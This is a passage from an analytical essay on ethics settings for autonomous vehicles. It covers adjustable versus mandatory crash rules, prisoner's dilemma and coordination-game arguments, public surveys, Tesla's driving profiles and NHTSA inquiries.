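Lin (2014) argues against adjustable settings in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, published two months after Millar's article. He acknowledges that they are popular, citing a survey in which 44% of respondents wanted a personal setting and only 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide. His first objection is that such a setting would not protect manufacturers from liability. He imagines settings that save men over women, rich people over poor people or Christians over Muslims. A victim could sue the manufacturer for writing an algorithm that made her a target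 and for allowing a customer to use it.

The knob avoids these examples because it uses no information about the victims except their number. But Lin adds that many people would also find it offensive to assume that one's own life matters more than those of five, 20 or 100 others. Limiting how far the knob can turn would partly answer this objection. Contissa and colleagues accept Lin's point about manufacturers when a setting is illegal.

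Hot Air's *You should have a say in your robot car's code of ethics* (2014) reprints part of an article that takes the opposite side. The article concedes that ethics settings could lead to complicated new lawsuits, as informed consent rules did in healthcare, but predicts that people will sue whatever roboticists do. It suggests that the law could treat a failure to obtain a user's informed consent on deep moral questions as a product defect, which would put manufacturers at risk if they did not offer a choice. This would change the law significantly, and it would protect users without giving pedestrians a chance to consent.

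Lin's second objection is that an ethics setting passes responsibility to customers without making the moral question any easier. A driver who swerves into a crowd in panic may have an excuse, but a passenger who chose to protect themselves has foreseen that others will be hit. Lin likens this to the difference between manslaughter and murder. The objection directly challenges the necessity argument, because the deliberation that Millar values could also count against the passenger in court.

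Defenders of the knob can reply that setting a preference for rare emergencies differs from planning to kill someone. This reply is more convincing at a setting of 0.6 than at 0.99. Lin suggests limiting manufacturers' liability by law, as some countries do for vaccine makers, or letting regulators set standards if the industry does not. Somebody would still have to choose the vehicle's ethics under either proposal.

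### When selfishness has a price

How passengers would set the knob may depend on what they give up under each setting. Contissa and colleagues' slides describe a preliminary simulation modelled on a public goods game. In such a game, players secretly put tokens into a shared pot, an organiser multiplies the contents, and all players receive an equal share, so each is tempted to let the others contribute. In the simulation, choosing an altruistic setting is equivalent to contributing tokens, and road safety is the shared benefit.

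The simulation had 1,000 AVs, each with a random initial setting, and ran for 1,000 generations. Each generation included 1,000 crashes that put one passenger's life against one pedestrian's, and the AVs adjusted their settings based on experience. The researchers varied the penalty attached to individual choices, which could represent a higher insurance premium, a fine or a guilty conscience. With a low penalty, the population quickly became egoistic. A medium penalty slowed the change, and a high one made the population altruistic.

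The result for low costs fits the claim, discussed in the next section, that free choice leads to a prisoner's dilemma. But the simulated AVs only responded to rewards, so the results are weak evidence of how many real people would put themselves first. They do suggest that whoever sets those costs could influence the outcome as much as passengers' moral convictions do.

In *A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) let the AV work out the setting itself, aiming for a compromise between the passenger's ethical preferences and society's values. According to a student's summary of a lecture by co-author Andrea Loreggia (cartabinaria's *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*), each simulated AV has its own neural network. The network estimates how much the lives on each side should count, based on who is in the vehicle, which moral attitude the passenger has selected, how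 many pedestrians are in danger and how badly each side could be hurt.

The networks behave at random at first. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, then picks the most successful ones and uses them to produce the next generation. An AV earns a reward if it swerves when the average AV would go straight, and receives a penalty if it goes straight when the average AV would swerve.

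This makes other vehicles' behaviour the standard for what society values. An AV in an egoistic population could earn rewards for being slightly less egoistic than the rest. On its own, the reward would keep pushing the whole population towards swerving, so the compromise depends on how much weight the designer gives to passengers' preferences. A poll could be a more stable target, because it would measure what people want instead of what other AVs currently do.

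Having a network learn the setting also weakens the legal argument for the knob. If the network calculates the final weight from many inputs, the passenger can less plausibly claim to have made the choice. The designer's position then becomes more like that of the programmer, whom the defence of necessity may not protect.

### Three ways to use a poll

Even if passengers have the final say, a poll could determine the default, the range of settings available, or what each setting costs.

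The default setting applies to everyone who never adjusts the knob. A pollster could set this default by asking, "How high a risk of death should an AV accept for its passenger to avoid certainly killing one pedestrian?" An answer of 50% corresponds to x = 0.67, and an answer of 100% to x = 0.5.

Because each answer is a single number, this poll avoids some of the problems with averaging preference vectors. Using the median as the default again protects against exaggeration. If people always prefer a default closer to their own answer, no one can gain by misreporting their answer, and no other default would beat the median in a majority vote.

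A default set by the poll follows majority rule but lets passengers who disagree choose another setting. If most passengers kept the default, the poll would decide most cases. A passenger who chose a more altruistic setting would bear most of the added risk themselves, while one who chose a more egoistic setting would shift risk to pedestrians, who may have voted for the default.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a motion planner that shifts some risk from vulnerable road users to the AV. The paper leaves open the weight of each ethical principle and the maximum acceptable risk, arguing that all road users should settle these values by social consensus. It also notes that countries, cultures and individuals may want different priorities, which fits a limited range of settings better than a single value.

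If the median respondent thought that an AV should accept a 33% risk to its passenger to avoid certainly killing a pedestrian, a regulator could set the upper limit at 0.75. A regulator more concerned about minority views could instead choose a limit that accommodated 90% of respondents, but this could expose pedestrians to vehicles that favour their passengers much more strongly. The poll would also have to include people who never use AVs, since they have the most to lose from a wide range of settings.

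A poll could also help to set the price of each setting. An insurer that charged only for the additional risk might not deter many people from choosing an egoistic setting. If such settings caused one extra death a year for every 100,000 vehicles that used them, and each death cost the insurer €1 million, the additional premium would be €10 a year. These figures are invented, but crashes of this kind are so rare that the true cost per vehicle could well be small. A price high enough to change behaviour would then require a deliberate tax, and poll respondents could say how high it should be.

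Such a tax would make it easier for rich people to put themselves first. Someone who could not afford the surcharge would have to accept a greater risk of dying for others, whatever their moral views. A limit on the knob's range treats rich and poor passengers alike, so it is the fairer way to restrain egoism.

### Robotaxis, shared cars and several passengers

The knob is easiest to defend when one person owns the car, chooses the setting and travels alone. In a robotaxi, a driverless vehicle that people hail for a single trip, the rider is not the owner, so either the rider or the operator could choose the setting. An operator that chooses is in much the same legal position as a programmer, because it is not the one in danger. If riders choose, the operator has to ask them, and a question on a phone just before a ten-minute trip would hardly prompt the soul-searching that Lin thinks a responsible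 choice requires. Riders could instead set a preference once, when they open an account.

In a car shared by a household or a club, one user might leave the knob at 0.95 and the next might drive off without noticing. The second passenger would not have chosen the setting, so neither Millar's argument nor the necessity defence would properly apply. Resetting the knob to the default after every trip would prevent this. An empty AV needs no setting, because no passenger's life is at risk.

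The problem is harder when a car carries several passengers. The slides include the question of whether having children, friends or family on board should make a difference, and the formula for groups gives all passengers the same weight. Someone who selects altruistic mode therefore makes that choice for everyone else in the car. If a friend in the back seat dies as a result, the person who set the knob cannot claim to have acted in self-preservation. They sacrificed one person to save others, the same kind of act that makes the programmer's position so uncertain.

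If each passenger had a separate knob, the AV would need a rule for combining their settings. Suppose two strangers share a robotaxi, with their knobs set to 0.5 and 0.9. If the AV used the average, 0.7, the second rider could raise it to 0.75 by choosing 1. Using the lower setting would let one rider give up the other's life, while using the higher one would let the more selfish rider decide for both of them and for every pedestrian. The AV could instead use the default whenever its passengers disagreed, and neither rider could manipulate this rule except by pretending to agree with the other. The default would then apply in more crashes as more people shared vehicles with strangers.

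## One setting for everyone: the prisoner's dilemma argument

A passenger who sets an AV to protect its occupants first shifts risk onto other people, who can do the same in return. In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (online 2016, print 2017), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that this would leave everyone in more danger. They want governments to impose a single mandatory ethics setting (MES) on all AVs. They appeal to self-interest rather than altruism, claiming that a car that might one day sacrifice its owner is still in the owner's interest, as long as all other cars follow the same rule.

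### From free choice to a single rule

The argument has four steps:

1. People who can choose a setting will choose one that protects them.
2. When everybody does this, more people die in crashes, and each person's own risk rises.
3. Nobody can solve the problem alone, because someone who gives up a protective setting takes on extra risk while everyone else's cars stay the same.
4. Each person therefore has reason to want a rule that binds everyone, and the best rule is one that minimises harm.

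The first step allows for some people starting with an altruistic setting. As Bracanović recounts the argument in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, these people eventually realise that selfish users are taking advantage of them and switch to a selfish setting.

For the second step, Gogoll and Müller use a numerical example, which Pan (2022) summarises in a set of slides, *Autonomous cars*. Three people travel in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in either car. Suppose one person is alone, the other two are together, and only one car's occupants can survive. If both cars are selfish and each is equally likely to determine the outcome, either one or two people die, for an average of 1.5 deaths. Under an MES, only the lone traveller dies, so each person's risk of death falls from 50% to 33%.

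That fall depends on everyone having the same chance of being the lone traveller. Someone who always travels alone dies in half of these cases if cars are selfish but in all of them under an MES, so the MES is a sacrifice for them, at least in crashes between two cars. For someone who always travels with a companion, the MES cuts the risk from 50% to zero. Gogoll and Müller consider whether an MES would encourage people to share cars for this reason.

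In the last step, the government turns the rule into an industry standard that binds manufacturers directly. Gogoll and Müller sum up the standard as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They doubt that manufacturers would agree on it voluntarily, because manufacturers are spread around the world and their customers may want something else.

### A payoff table for two families

The Adlers and the Browns each have three family members and one AV. One member of each family rides in the family's AV while the other two walk together. Each AV has a one-in-a-million chance per year of facing a dilemma in which it must kill either its passenger or the two walkers from the other family. An impartial AV minimises deaths, so it kills its passenger, while a protective AV kills the walkers.

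The table gives the deaths each family can expect per million years.

| | Browns choose impartial | Browns choose protective |
|---|---|---|
| **Adlers choose impartial** | Adlers 1, Browns 1 | Adlers 3, Browns 0 |
| **Adlers choose protective** | Adlers 0, Browns 3 | Adlers 2, Browns 2 |

If each family cares only about its own members, three inequalities make this a prisoner's dilemma. From the Adlers' point of view, they are:

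- 0 < 1: if the Browns are impartial, the Adlers do better with a protective AV.
- 2 < 3: if the Browns are protective, the Adlers again do better with a protective AV.
- 1 < 2: both families do better if both are impartial than if both are protective.

The Browns face the same payoffs, so both families choose protective AVs. This is the only Nash equilibrium, but each family's risk is twice what it would be if both chose impartial AVs. A law requiring impartial AVs would therefore make both families safer.

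The third inequality arises because an AV that minimises deaths sacrifices its passenger only when this saves more than one other person. So if families spend equal time inside and outside AVs, they always lose more from other people's protective settings than they gain from their own.

The first two inequalities are less secure because they assume that the Adlers give no weight to the Browns' lives. Suppose instead that each family counts a death in the other family as 0.6 of a death in its own. With only this change, the Adlers' totals are as follows.

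| | Browns choose impartial | Browns choose protective |
|---|---|---|
| **Adlers choose impartial** | 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 | 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 3.0 |
| **Adlers choose protective** | 0 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 |

Now the impartial setting is better for both the Adlers and the Browns, whatever the other family does. Both choose it freely, so there is no prisoner's dilemma for the law to correct. Any weight above 0.5 has this effect, or any weight above 0.1 if the AV would have to kill ten walkers to save its passenger.

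This also casts doubt on the claim that altruistic users would switch once they noticed selfish ones. In the second table, the Adlers do better by staying impartial even if the Browns are protective. They would switch only if they stopped caring about the Browns in response. Resentment of free riders is common enough to make that plausible, but crashes of this kind are so rare that few people would find out how others had set their cars.

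The argument also fails if the Adlers never walk, because a protective Brown AV then cannot hurt them. They expect no deaths if everyone is protective and one if everyone is impartial, so an MES makes them worse off. It may still be a fair rule, but they no longer have a self-interested reason to accept it.

### What people say they would buy

The six surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues remain the best-known attempt to measure how selfish people would be. Between June and November 2015, the researchers questioned 1,928 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people earn small sums for online tasks. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints their paper with explanatory notes.

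| Study | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | 23% approved of the sacrifice if it saved one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | The median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for an AV that protects its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and a relative |
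| 4 | 267 | Out of 100 points to divide among algorithms, the self-sacrificing one got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's AVs and 33 for the respondent's own |
| 5 | 376 | Average support for enforcing the sacrifice by law stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | The median likelihood of buying was 59 without government regulation and 21 with it |

Studies 3 and 4 support the first step of Gogoll and Müller's argument. Bracanović cites a starker poll, in which 64% of participants would have sacrificed a child to save themselves.

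Studies 5 and 6 raise a problem for the last step, because respondents resisted the law that would get them out of the dilemma. Even for an AV that would save ten people, average support for legal enforcement was only about 40 out of 100. However, the scenarios described certain deaths, so respondents saw the sacrifice but not the lower overall risk that an MES is meant to bring. Bonnefon and colleagues also caution that the results reflect opinion at the very start of a new public issue and may not last.

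Results from later surveys are more mixed. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in the United Kingdom and 346 in Japan. They offered one program that would save the most people, one that would save the car's occupants, one that would save the pedestrians, and a random choice.

| | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
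| Most popular program for all AVs | Save the most (55%) | Save the pedestrians (55%) |
| Would choose "save the occupants" for their own car | 23% | 16% |
| Would choose it if a young relative often rode in the car | 57% | 40% |
| Would choose "save the pedestrians" if a young relative often walked | 50% | 74% |

Fewer than a quarter of respondents in either country wanted a protective car for themselves. In a separate test that included prices, the average British buyer would have needed a discount of about £3,170, and the average Japanese buyer about £6,470, to choose a car that favours its occupants instead of one that saves the most people. These results suggest that many people would choose a considerate setting if they could.

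But the answers shifted sharply when respondents thought about their families. Parents who drive their children to school every day think of them without a researcher's prompt, so the 57% may be closer to how British parents would choose. Takaguchi and colleagues also cite a survey of 580 people in China, who were willing to pay more for a car that saves its occupants. Neither of Takaguchi's own samples was representative, and respondents may have given answers that made them look good.

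Two other studies suggest that the selfish result depends on how researchers pose the question. Martin, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that moral judgements and purchase choices changed when people had access to both perspectives, with an equal chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian. Gogoll and Müller's example puts people in a similar position. Krügel showed 1,807 people in a representative German survey traffic situations that involved risks instead of certain deaths. Respondents were willing to accept some risk to benefit other road users. Since everyday driving mostly involves small risks, free choice may cause less trouble there than in cases involving certain deaths.

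### How a life-saving rule could cost lives

Bonnefon and colleagues warn that an MES could delay the adoption of AVs, which could kill more people than the setting saves. Takaguchi and colleagues call this the "utility paradox". Before hearing about any crash program, 74% of their British respondents said they were likely to buy an AV within ten years. This fell to 47% if all AVs had to protect their occupants. A requirement to save the most people had almost the same average score (4.14 out of 7, compared with 4.13). In Japan, the share of likely buyers fell from 82% to 60% under a requirement to save pedestrians, the most popular of the three requirements.

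A hypothetical country illustrates what such a drop might mean. Its human drivers cause 10,000 deaths a year, and AVs would cause 90% fewer for the same amount of traffic. The deaths caused by each type of vehicle are proportional to its share of traffic.

| | 74% of vehicles are AVs | 47% of vehicles are AVs |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from human-driven vehicles | 2,600 | 5,300 |
| Deaths from AVs | 740 | 470 |
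| Total | 3,340 | 5,770 |

The lower uptake causes 2,430 more deaths a year. An ethics setting affects only the deaths from AVs, so even one that prevented all 470 of them would not offset this increase. A real setting would prevent far fewer, because most crashes involve no choice between lives. If it prevented 1% of deaths from AVs, it would save about seven people a year when 74% of vehicles were AVs, and would need more than 300 years to make up for one year of reduced uptake.

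This arithmetic does not show that an MES would put off a quarter of the population. Takaguchi's respondents gave the 74% figure before reading about AVs that kill people on purpose, and that reading could have discouraged them regardless of who chose the setting.

The survey also did not ask directly how likely people would be to buy an AV if they could choose its program. Takaguchi and colleagues infer this from the 77% of British respondents and 79% of Japanese ones who were willing to buy an AV with at least one of the three programs. However, the question described a world in which every AV had the same program. A person who would buy an impartial car if all cars were impartial might refuse one if neighbours could choose protective cars. This is the worry behind the prisoner's dilemma argument, so the survey may overstate the appeal of free choice.

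People's reluctance might also fade. Someone who hails a robotaxi does not have to buy a car, and a good safety record may matter more to them than a rule for crashes they never expect to see. Still, a regulator who wants to save lives has to take even a small drop in uptake seriously. In the invented country, a drop of less than a tenth of a percentage point would cancel the benefit of a setting that prevented 1% of deaths from AVs.

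### Whether programming makes people less selfish

In the first step of their argument, Gogoll and Müller predict that people who program a vehicle in advance will act selfishly. The closest experimental evidence suggests the opposite. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) gave participants social dilemmas about AVs, in which self-interest, such as comfort, conflicted with a collective interest, such as the environment. People programmed their vehicles to cooperate more than they themselves did when driving.

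*Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) describes research with 1,225 volunteers. The researchers had expected the opposite result. Gratch told Military Embedded Systems that earlier work on human intermediaries had suggested people might become more selfish when a machine represented them. De Melo and colleagues' explanation for the greater selflessness is that selfish short-term rewards are less prominent in people's minds when they write a program than when they act in the moment. They also found the effect in an abstract dilemma, so it does not seem peculiar to cars.

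This weakens the assumption that a personal setting must be selfish, but it does not refute the argument for an MES. The experiment compared programming with driving, whereas Gogoll and Müller compare two ways of programming. Someone can cooperate more when programming a car than when driving it and still put their own survival first. The stakes also differ, because comfort is a brief pleasure that is easy to discount in advance, but a person who programs a car for a fatal crash is probably already thinking about death. According to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, the participants made the decisions as owners, while in practice manufacturers and governments would also have a say.

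*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports a related experiment in which participants had to contribute to a shared fund to avoid a possible loss for the whole group. Groups contributed more and succeeded more often when each person delegated the decisions to an artificial agent, yet participants wrongly believed that such agents would contribute less. Cooperation among AV users could be fragile if they made the same mistake, because those willing to be impartial only if others were might needlessly give up their impartial settings. Publishing statistics on the settings people had chosen would then achieve some of what a law would, provided that most of those settings were impartial.

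The benefit was also smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) describes a wider pattern, the "machine penalty", in which people cooperate less with machines than with other people. It cites human drivers' treatment of AVs as an everyday example. So even if people who program AVs cooperate, some of those who share the road with the AVs may not.

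### No settings, or a default with an exit

Bracanović thinks the debate between personal and mandatory ethics settings (PES and MES) overlooks a third option, no ethics settings (NES), and he describes the choice among the three as a trilemma. Under NES, an AV has no programmed rule for choosing one human life over another.

Bracanović objects to a PES on both Kantian and utilitarian grounds. The Kantian objection is that passengers who program their cars to kill others for their own safety use those people merely as means, since nobody can presume that a pedestrian has agreed to this. The utilitarian objection is that a selfish setting is partial and leads to more deaths. An MES avoids the selfishness, but he argues that it takes life-and-death decisions away from individuals and lets the state use the person it sacrifices merely as a means.

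Bracanović also objects to an MES on utilitarian grounds. He compares imposing one to letting a surgeon kill a healthy visitor whose organs could save five patients. Most utilitarians reject the killing because it would make people afraid of hospitals. Bracanović expects a similar dread if everyone knew that a car might kill them because they happened to be outnumbered on a particular street.

One reply is that the visitor is in no danger until the surgeon acts, while people near a road already face a risk from traffic, which an MES lowers on average. Bracanović answers with John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random as organ donors. That scheme could also improve the average person's chance of survival, but people would still find it terrifying. The comparison is a fair warning about public reactions, but it cannot show that an MES would cause such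 fear. Bracanović says he is making a conceptual point, not measuring psychological effects.

He accepts that an MES would save more lives than either alternative. NES is his choice because he thinks it does better than a PES on deaths and better than both on principle. The first half of that claim depends on which crashes occur. Suppose that an AV without a setting simply brakes in its lane:

- If several pedestrians are ahead and swerving would kill one passer-by, it hits the group. Even an egoistic AV would swerve, because its passenger is safe either way.
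- If a truck is ahead and swerving would kill several pedestrians, it hits the truck and spares them. An egoistic AV would swerve into them.

Without knowing how common each type of crash is, nobody can say whether NES or a selfish PES kills more people.

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that AVs should brake by default in crash scenarios rather than take evasive action. This would make them easy to predict and would not require them to count or compare victims. But a law requiring every AV to brake in its lane would also impose a mandatory setting, one that ignores the number of lives at stake. Krügel adds that braking does not avoid the ethical questions that arise when AVs distribute risk in ordinary traffic.

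Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, asks who should decide and rejects the idea that the only options are a PES or an MES. He draws on research into choice architecture, which studies how the way options are presented influences what people choose. He proposes a hybrid that would require every AV to have a mandated default setting but give users limited control over it.

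Suppose, in the two-family example, that AVs are impartial by default and a fifth of families switch to a protective setting. Average deaths per family rise from 1 to 1.2, compared with 2 if everyone switched, so the hybrid keeps 80% of the benefit of a full MES. It may also keep reluctant buyers in the market, which matters much more on the earlier figures.

The benefit is not evenly shared, however. Families that keep the default can expect 1.4 deaths, while those that opt out can expect only 0.4. The hybrid therefore still tempts people to opt out, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and relies on most of them not bothering to. Tighter limits on user control would reduce the unfairness and the temptation, but would also make the hybrid less appealing to the buyers it is meant to attract.

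### What a mandatory setting needs a poll for

Gogoll and Müller derive the content of their MES from a thought experiment rather than a poll. They ask what rule people would agree to if each wanted to lower their own risk. Whether a rule lowers that risk depends on how crashes happen, not on what respondents believe about ethics, so the derivation would stay the same even if 70% of the public preferred a rule that killed more people.

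To program an AV to minimise harm, an engineer still needs to know how many serious injuries are as bad as one death, whether a child's life counts for more than a pensioner's, and what the AV should do when one life is at stake on each side. Self-interest does not settle all of these questions, because two people who care equally about their own safety can disagree about whether paralysis is nearly as bad as death. A poll could supply some of these weights, but people might exaggerate their answers to shift the result.

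To measure acceptance, a poll has to ask whether people would support the rule as law and use a vehicle that followed it. Given Bonnefon and colleagues' results, a government would be wrong to treat moral approval of a sacrifice as consent to a law requiring it.

Bracanović objects that no vote can make an MES right, any more than a referendum could settle the ethics of abortion or capital punishment. He is right that a majority can be mistaken, but an acceptance poll has the more modest use of predicting how many people will switch to AVs, which affects how many lives any setting saves.

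For that reason, the choice of setting cannot be kept entirely separate from whether people would accept it. Japanese respondents rated their likelihood of buying an AV at 4.77 out of 7 if all AVs had to save pedestrians, but at 4.17 if all had to save the most people. A rule that always favoured pedestrians would sometimes kill everyone in a full car to spare one person on foot, but it could still save more lives overall if enough people gave up driving because of it. A regulator whose only aim was to reduce deaths might therefore choose a setting that does not minimise deaths in each crash, and would need a survey to identify it.

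The same reasoning would support accommodating any preference if doing so sold enough cars. If buyers insisted on AVs that spared the rich before the poor, a regulator who looked only at uptake would have to consider allowing them.

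## Vehicles with different settings on the same road

Driving profiles, which let a driver choose how fast and how assertively a car's software drives, are the closest thing on sale to a personal ethics setting. Tesla offers five in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches. A car running FSD is not an AV in the sense used so far, because the driver must be ready to take over at any moment. But the profiles already put cars with different settings on the same roads, as personal ethics settings would.

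### What a driving profile changes

The Model 3 manual, in Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, listed these profiles in August 2026.

| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth | At or below the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, matching the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

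The default profile is Sloth, and drivers can switch profiles with a scroll button on the steering wheel. The car keeps the last choice for the next trip and links it to the individual driver's stored preferences. A similar link would help with the shared car whose last user left the ethical knob at 0.95, if everyone had their own account.

The set of profiles has changed. The edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* for some older Model S cars has only Chill, Standard and Hurry, plus a maximum speed offset that the driver sets as a percentage. An early test version offered Chill, Average and Assertive. TechSpot's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta offers automated driving profiles* describes Average as keeping a "medium" following distance. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*, both Average and Assertive allowed illegal rolling stops, in which a car slows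 at a stop sign without halting. Both outlets found the profiles hard to tell apart in ordinary driving. The current manual mentions following distance but doesn't describe it as varying with the profile.

Tesla introduced its Mad Max mode in October 2025. In a release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, the company promised higher speeds and more lane changes than in Hurry mode. Some drivers soon wrote on social media that their cars could exceed the speed limit in Mad Max mode. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said on 24 October that it was asking Tesla for information. The agency added that the human driver was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

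NHTSA (2025) had already opened an investigation into FSD on 7 October, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 incidents in which cars reportedly ran red lights, entered oncoming lanes or broke similar rules. Fourteen of these incidents were crashes, and 23 people were injured. In December, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla for the software version and the timing of any warning in each incident, and for an assessment of whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each confirmed or alleged crash. It did not ask which speed profile the driver had selected. Unless the vehicle logs record the profile, Tesla's answers cannot show whether cars in Mad Max break the rules more often than cars in Sloth.

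NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 February to supply part of this information. In March, Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported that the investigation was still running, as were investigations into crashes in poor visibility and how Tesla reports crashes. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, of which there are about 1,000, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. It has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. The outcome of the questions about Mad Max is unclear, and the profile was still in the manual in August.

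### Choosing a speed is not choosing a victim

A driving profile affects how often the car gets into danger and how hard it hits, while an ethics setting affects who is harmed once a crash is unavoidable. But a faster profile still moves risk from the people in the car to the people around it.

Suppose the software takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 20.7 metres, and one travelling at 60 km/h in about 28.2 metres. If a child steps out 21 metres ahead, the slower car stops just in time, but the faster car is still travelling at about 36 km/h when it reaches the child. Its passengers would probably be unhurt, and the extra speed saves them two minutes on a ten-kilometre trip.

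The Moral Machine had no question about how much extra risk to pedestrians is acceptable for a given saving in time, although people make this trade-off on every journey. A poll could include one, and the answers might matter to more people than views on whom a vehicle should hit.

Profiles also make a car's behaviour harder for others to anticipate. A driver who sees a Tesla approaching a junction does not know whether it is set to Sloth or Mad Max. Even the person inside cannot be sure what the car will do, since Tesla warns its drivers never to predict where FSD will stop or continue at an intersection.

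### Left or right

Two AVs approach each other on a narrow road, too late to stop. Each must move to its own left or right. They pass safely if both move right or both move left, but collide if one moves left and the other right, because that puts them on the same side of the road. In the table, each vehicle gets 1 point for passing safely and 0 for a collision, with the first vehicle's points listed first.

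| | Second vehicle moves left | Second vehicle moves right |
|---|---|---|
| **First vehicle moves left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First vehicle moves right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The choice can also be a moral one. Suppose moving right takes each vehicle close to people walking on the verge, while moving left takes it close to cyclists behind the other vehicle. In a poll, 70% of respondents want both vehicles to move right and 30% want both to move left. Almost everyone in either group would prefer the other group's answer to a head-on crash.

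Under majority rule, both vehicles move right and pass. If each vehicle instead draws independently from a 70/30 lottery, both move right in 49% of encounters (0.7 × 0.7) and both move left in 9% (0.3 × 0.3). In the remaining 42%, they choose differently and collide. The proportion of mismatches is 2p(1 − p), where p is the majority's share. This proportion is 18% for a 90/10 split and rises to 50% for an even split, where the minority also has the strongest claim to a share of the decisions.

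Separate draws are not a Nash equilibrium either. If the other vehicle moves right 70% of the time, a vehicle that always moves right passes safely in 70% of encounters, compared with 58% if it draws. A manufacturer would therefore have reason to abandon the lottery, and its competitors would then have a stronger reason to do the same. The result would be majority rule, which is stable in this game because nobody gains by moving left when everyone else moves right. This problem needs an agreement but little enforcement, unlike the prisoner's dilemma used to argue for a mandatory setting.

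The vehicles can keep the 70/30 split if they use the same random draw. For example, a regulator could broadcast a new random number every second, and both vehicles could apply the number for the second in which they detected the danger. Both would then move right in 70% of encounters and left in 30%, without colliding. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because neither vehicle gains by ignoring the signal as long as the other follows it. The sealed seeds described earlier would not achieve this, because they give each vehicle its own secret sequence.

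A shared draw works only if both vehicles identify the same encounter, use the same weights and have synchronised clocks. They could confirm this by radio, but the link can fail. If it failed in 5% of encounters and the vehicles then made separate draws, 2.1% of all encounters would end in a collision. It would be better for both to move right whenever the link failed. But if only one vehicle detected the failure, the other would still follow the shared draw and move left 30% of the time.

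The other forms of proportional response have similar problems. With a fixed draw, two vehicles picked at random have a 42% chance of disagreeing, and a pair that disagrees will do so every time they meet. With a quota, both vehicles need the same record of past cases to be sure of agreeing. In the earlier example with ten respondents, a vehicle that had two previous cases on record would choose the minority's outcome, while one that had three would choose the majority's.

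Aviation shows both the value of such agreements and the danger of following them only in part. When two airliners come too close, their collision-avoidance systems coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Over the German town of Überlingen in 2002, one crew followed its system's instruction to descend, but the other crew also descended because a controller had told them to. The aircraft collided, and 71 people died.

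AVs will also meet human drivers, who cannot take part in a shared draw. If 90% of drivers would instinctively move right, an AV that always moves right would collide with 10% of them, while one that uses a lottery to move right 70% of the time would collide with 34%. A shared draw would therefore need an exception for every encounter with a human, whereas a common rule could follow what most drivers already do.

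### When users or countries choose the rule

If users could choose between left and right, and 70% chose right, two randomly chosen vehicles would again disagree in 42% of encounters. Real proposals would let users choose weights or ethical theories instead of directions, but vehicles with different settings could still conflict.

Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose letting users choose from six ethical approaches on the vehicle's screen. Each approach is a ranking of eight concerns, such as harming as few people as possible, not harming passengers and not harming animals. In an unavoidable collision, the vehicle checks the available manoeuvres against the user's chosen ranking and the law, which could forbid trading several lives for one.

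All six rankings put protecting the vehicle's own passengers above protecting other vehicles with people in them, even the utilitarian ranking, which puts the number of people harmed first. If two vehicles, each carrying one passenger, used the utilitarian setting and only one passenger could escape injury, each vehicle could try to protect its own. Giving everyone the same setting therefore does not guarantee coordination if that setting favours "my passengers", who are different people in each vehicle.

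One obstacle to a better rule is that a vehicle would have to find out who is in the other vehicle. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues note that this would require the two vehicles to communicate, which raises privacy questions. They left simulation for future work and do not discuss what happens when vehicles with different settings meet.

Different settings can sometimes help. Suppose two AVs meet on a single-lane mountain road and can avoid a crash only if at least one swerves into a ditch. Swerving causes the vehicle's passenger 2 points of harm, and a crash causes each passenger 10. The total harm is 20 if neither vehicle swerves, 4 if both do, and only 2 if one swerves and the other does not. Game theorists call this a game of chicken.

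If one AV broadcasts that it will not swerve, the other can protect its passenger by swerving, which causes that passenger 2 points of harm instead of 10. Broadcasting settings could therefore prevent many crashes, but it would also reward passengers who choose never to give way. They would stay out of the ditch as long as the other vehicle could give way. If everyone chose that setting, every such encounter would end in a crash. A better rule would decide who yields by something passengers cannot easily manipulate, such as which vehicle is going uphill.

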